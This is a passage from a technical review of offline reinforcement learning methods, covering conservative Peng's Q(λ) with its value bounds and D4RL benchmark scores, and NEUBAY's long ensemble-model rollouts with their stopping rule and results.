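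With a fixed behaviour policy, the values converge to those of a mixture policy that follows π_β with probability λ and the learned policy π with probability 1−λ at each step. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat this bias as useful because it keeps the values closer to behaviour that the data cover. Their method, conservative Peng's Q(λ) (CPQL), replaces the one-step target in conservative Q-learning with a λ-weighted target and leaves the penalty term unchanged.

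The contraction factor is γ(1−λ)/(1−γλ). At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, this is about 0.908, so the error multiplier is 10.9 instead of 100. But Kim and Oh's bound on the sampling error of one backup grows by a factor of 1/(1−γλ), which is 9.2 here. Multiplying the two gives

(1−γλ)/(1−γ) · 1/(1−γλ) = 1/(1−γ)

so the bound on the accumulated sampling error is the same for every λ. Only errors that do not grow with the length of the target, such as regression errors, benefit from the smaller multiplier.

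The penalty on the mixture's value is smaller than in CQL. It averages αD over the actions of π and zero over the recorded actions, so its average over the mixture is (1−λ)αD per step. Here D measures how far π departs from π_β.

Kim and Oh prove that the mixture's learned value is a lower bound on its true value if α is large enough. As in CQL, the required α grows without limit as π approaches the behaviour policy. They also show that, ignoring sampling error, the mixture that maximises the penalised value has a true return of at least

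J(π_β) + α(1−λ)/(1−γ) · (average of D over the states the mixture visits)

where J(π_β) is the behaviour policy's return. With sampling error, α must be large enough for the second term to outweigh it.

A further bound compares the mixture with the optimal policy. It has one part proportional to λ and to the distance between the behaviour policy and the optimal one, and another, from the penalty, proportional to (1−λ)α. Raising λ helps when the data come from a good policy and may hurt when they do not. The bound shows the direction of this trade-off but can be too loose to estimate its size. For example, if γ = 0.99, λ = 0.5, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the policies differ on 10% of their actions, the part proportional to λ is 1,000, although the loss cannot exceed 100.

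These guarantees apply to the mixture, but the practical algorithm trains only π and has no model of the behaviour policy to mix in. The values of π and the mixture can differ substantially. In the dataset where 1% of the transitions use an action with a reward of 0.8, always choosing that action has a value of 8, but mixing it equally with the recorded behaviour has a value of only about 6.5.

In experiments on the D4RL benchmark, CPQL used recorded stretches of at most five steps. The table gives average scores:

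| Datasets | CQL | Best other method | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 robot locomotion | 67.3 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 8 robotic hand | 11.7 | 21.1 | 20.8 |
| 6 maze | 50.6 | 63.0 | 66.3 |

CPQL was also less sensitive than CQL to the choice of α on a two-legged walking robot. But in one small maze with varied starting points, CPQL scored 68.6 and CQL scored 84.0. Kim and Oh warn that multi-step targets can be worse than one-step targets on low-quality data, although CPQL beat CQL on all three datasets from random policies.

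Kim and Oh also combined the CQL penalty with uncorrected n-step targets. This combination learned faster than CPQL over the first 200,000 training steps, but its performance then fell. Two methods that correct for the difference between policies declined in the same way. Kim and Oh attribute one decline to the need to estimate the behaviour policy and the other to unstable updates with continuous actions.

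### Long rollouts in learned models

A learned model of the environment lets the learner look many steps ahead without following the behaviour policy. The learner starts from a recorded state and chooses actions with its own policy, while the model predicts the rewards and next states. After H steps, the value estimate has weight γ^H, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.53 for 64 steps and 0.006 for 512. This removes the bias towards recorded actions, but errors in the model accumulate along the path.

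*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* presents NEUBAY, a method that uses such rollouts in place of a penalty. It trains 100 models, treats them as equally plausible descriptions of the environment, and looks for a policy with the highest average return across them. Each rollout uses a single model throughout, and the policy's actions depend on what has happened so far, so the policy can learn during use which model fits best.

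The paper illustrates this with two actions, only one of which appears in the data. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always chooses the recorded action. NEUBAY's policy tries the other one briefly and keeps it if it gives more reward. This loses a little reward when the unrecorded action is worse and gains much more when it is clearly better. It also relaxes the usual offline problem, because the policy corrects its mistakes after deployment. This approach is less attractive in settings such as medicine, where even a brief trial of a bad action can do harm.

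To keep model errors from compounding, a rollout stops when the models' predictions of the next step differ more than they do for any recorded state-action pair. The networks also normalise their internal features, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step, so its drift over H steps is at most proportional to H. Without this normalisation, predictions in one test began to diverge after about ten steps.

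The stopping rule allows rollouts far longer than usual for this kind of method. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. Stopping rollouts earlier, by lowering the disagreement limit to the level that 10% of the recorded pairs exceed, reduced the average score on 12 locomotion datasets from 80.1 to 22.5 and made the learned values far too high. Shorter rollouts gave more weight to the bootstrapped value, and no penalty kept that value low.

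NEUBAY achieved the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. Its results depended on the quality of the recorded behaviour and on how much of the environment the data covered:

| Type of data | Number of datasets | Among the best methods on |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

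It averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, close to the best conservative method's 83.6 and well above CQL's 61.6. On six maze datasets, it averaged only 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best conservative method that also uses a model. The paper attributes the low maze average to sparse rewards, and to narrow data and frequent physical contact, which make the environment hard to model.

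Adding an uncertainty penalty did not solve the maze problem. On the four mazes where NEUBAY had any success, even a small penalty reduced the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. But on medium-quality data for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Averaged over the locomotion datasets, small penalties made almost no difference and large ones reduced performance. Two of NEUBAY's settings were also tuned for each dataset by running policies in the real environment, so even without a penalty, it still needed information that an offline learner lacks.
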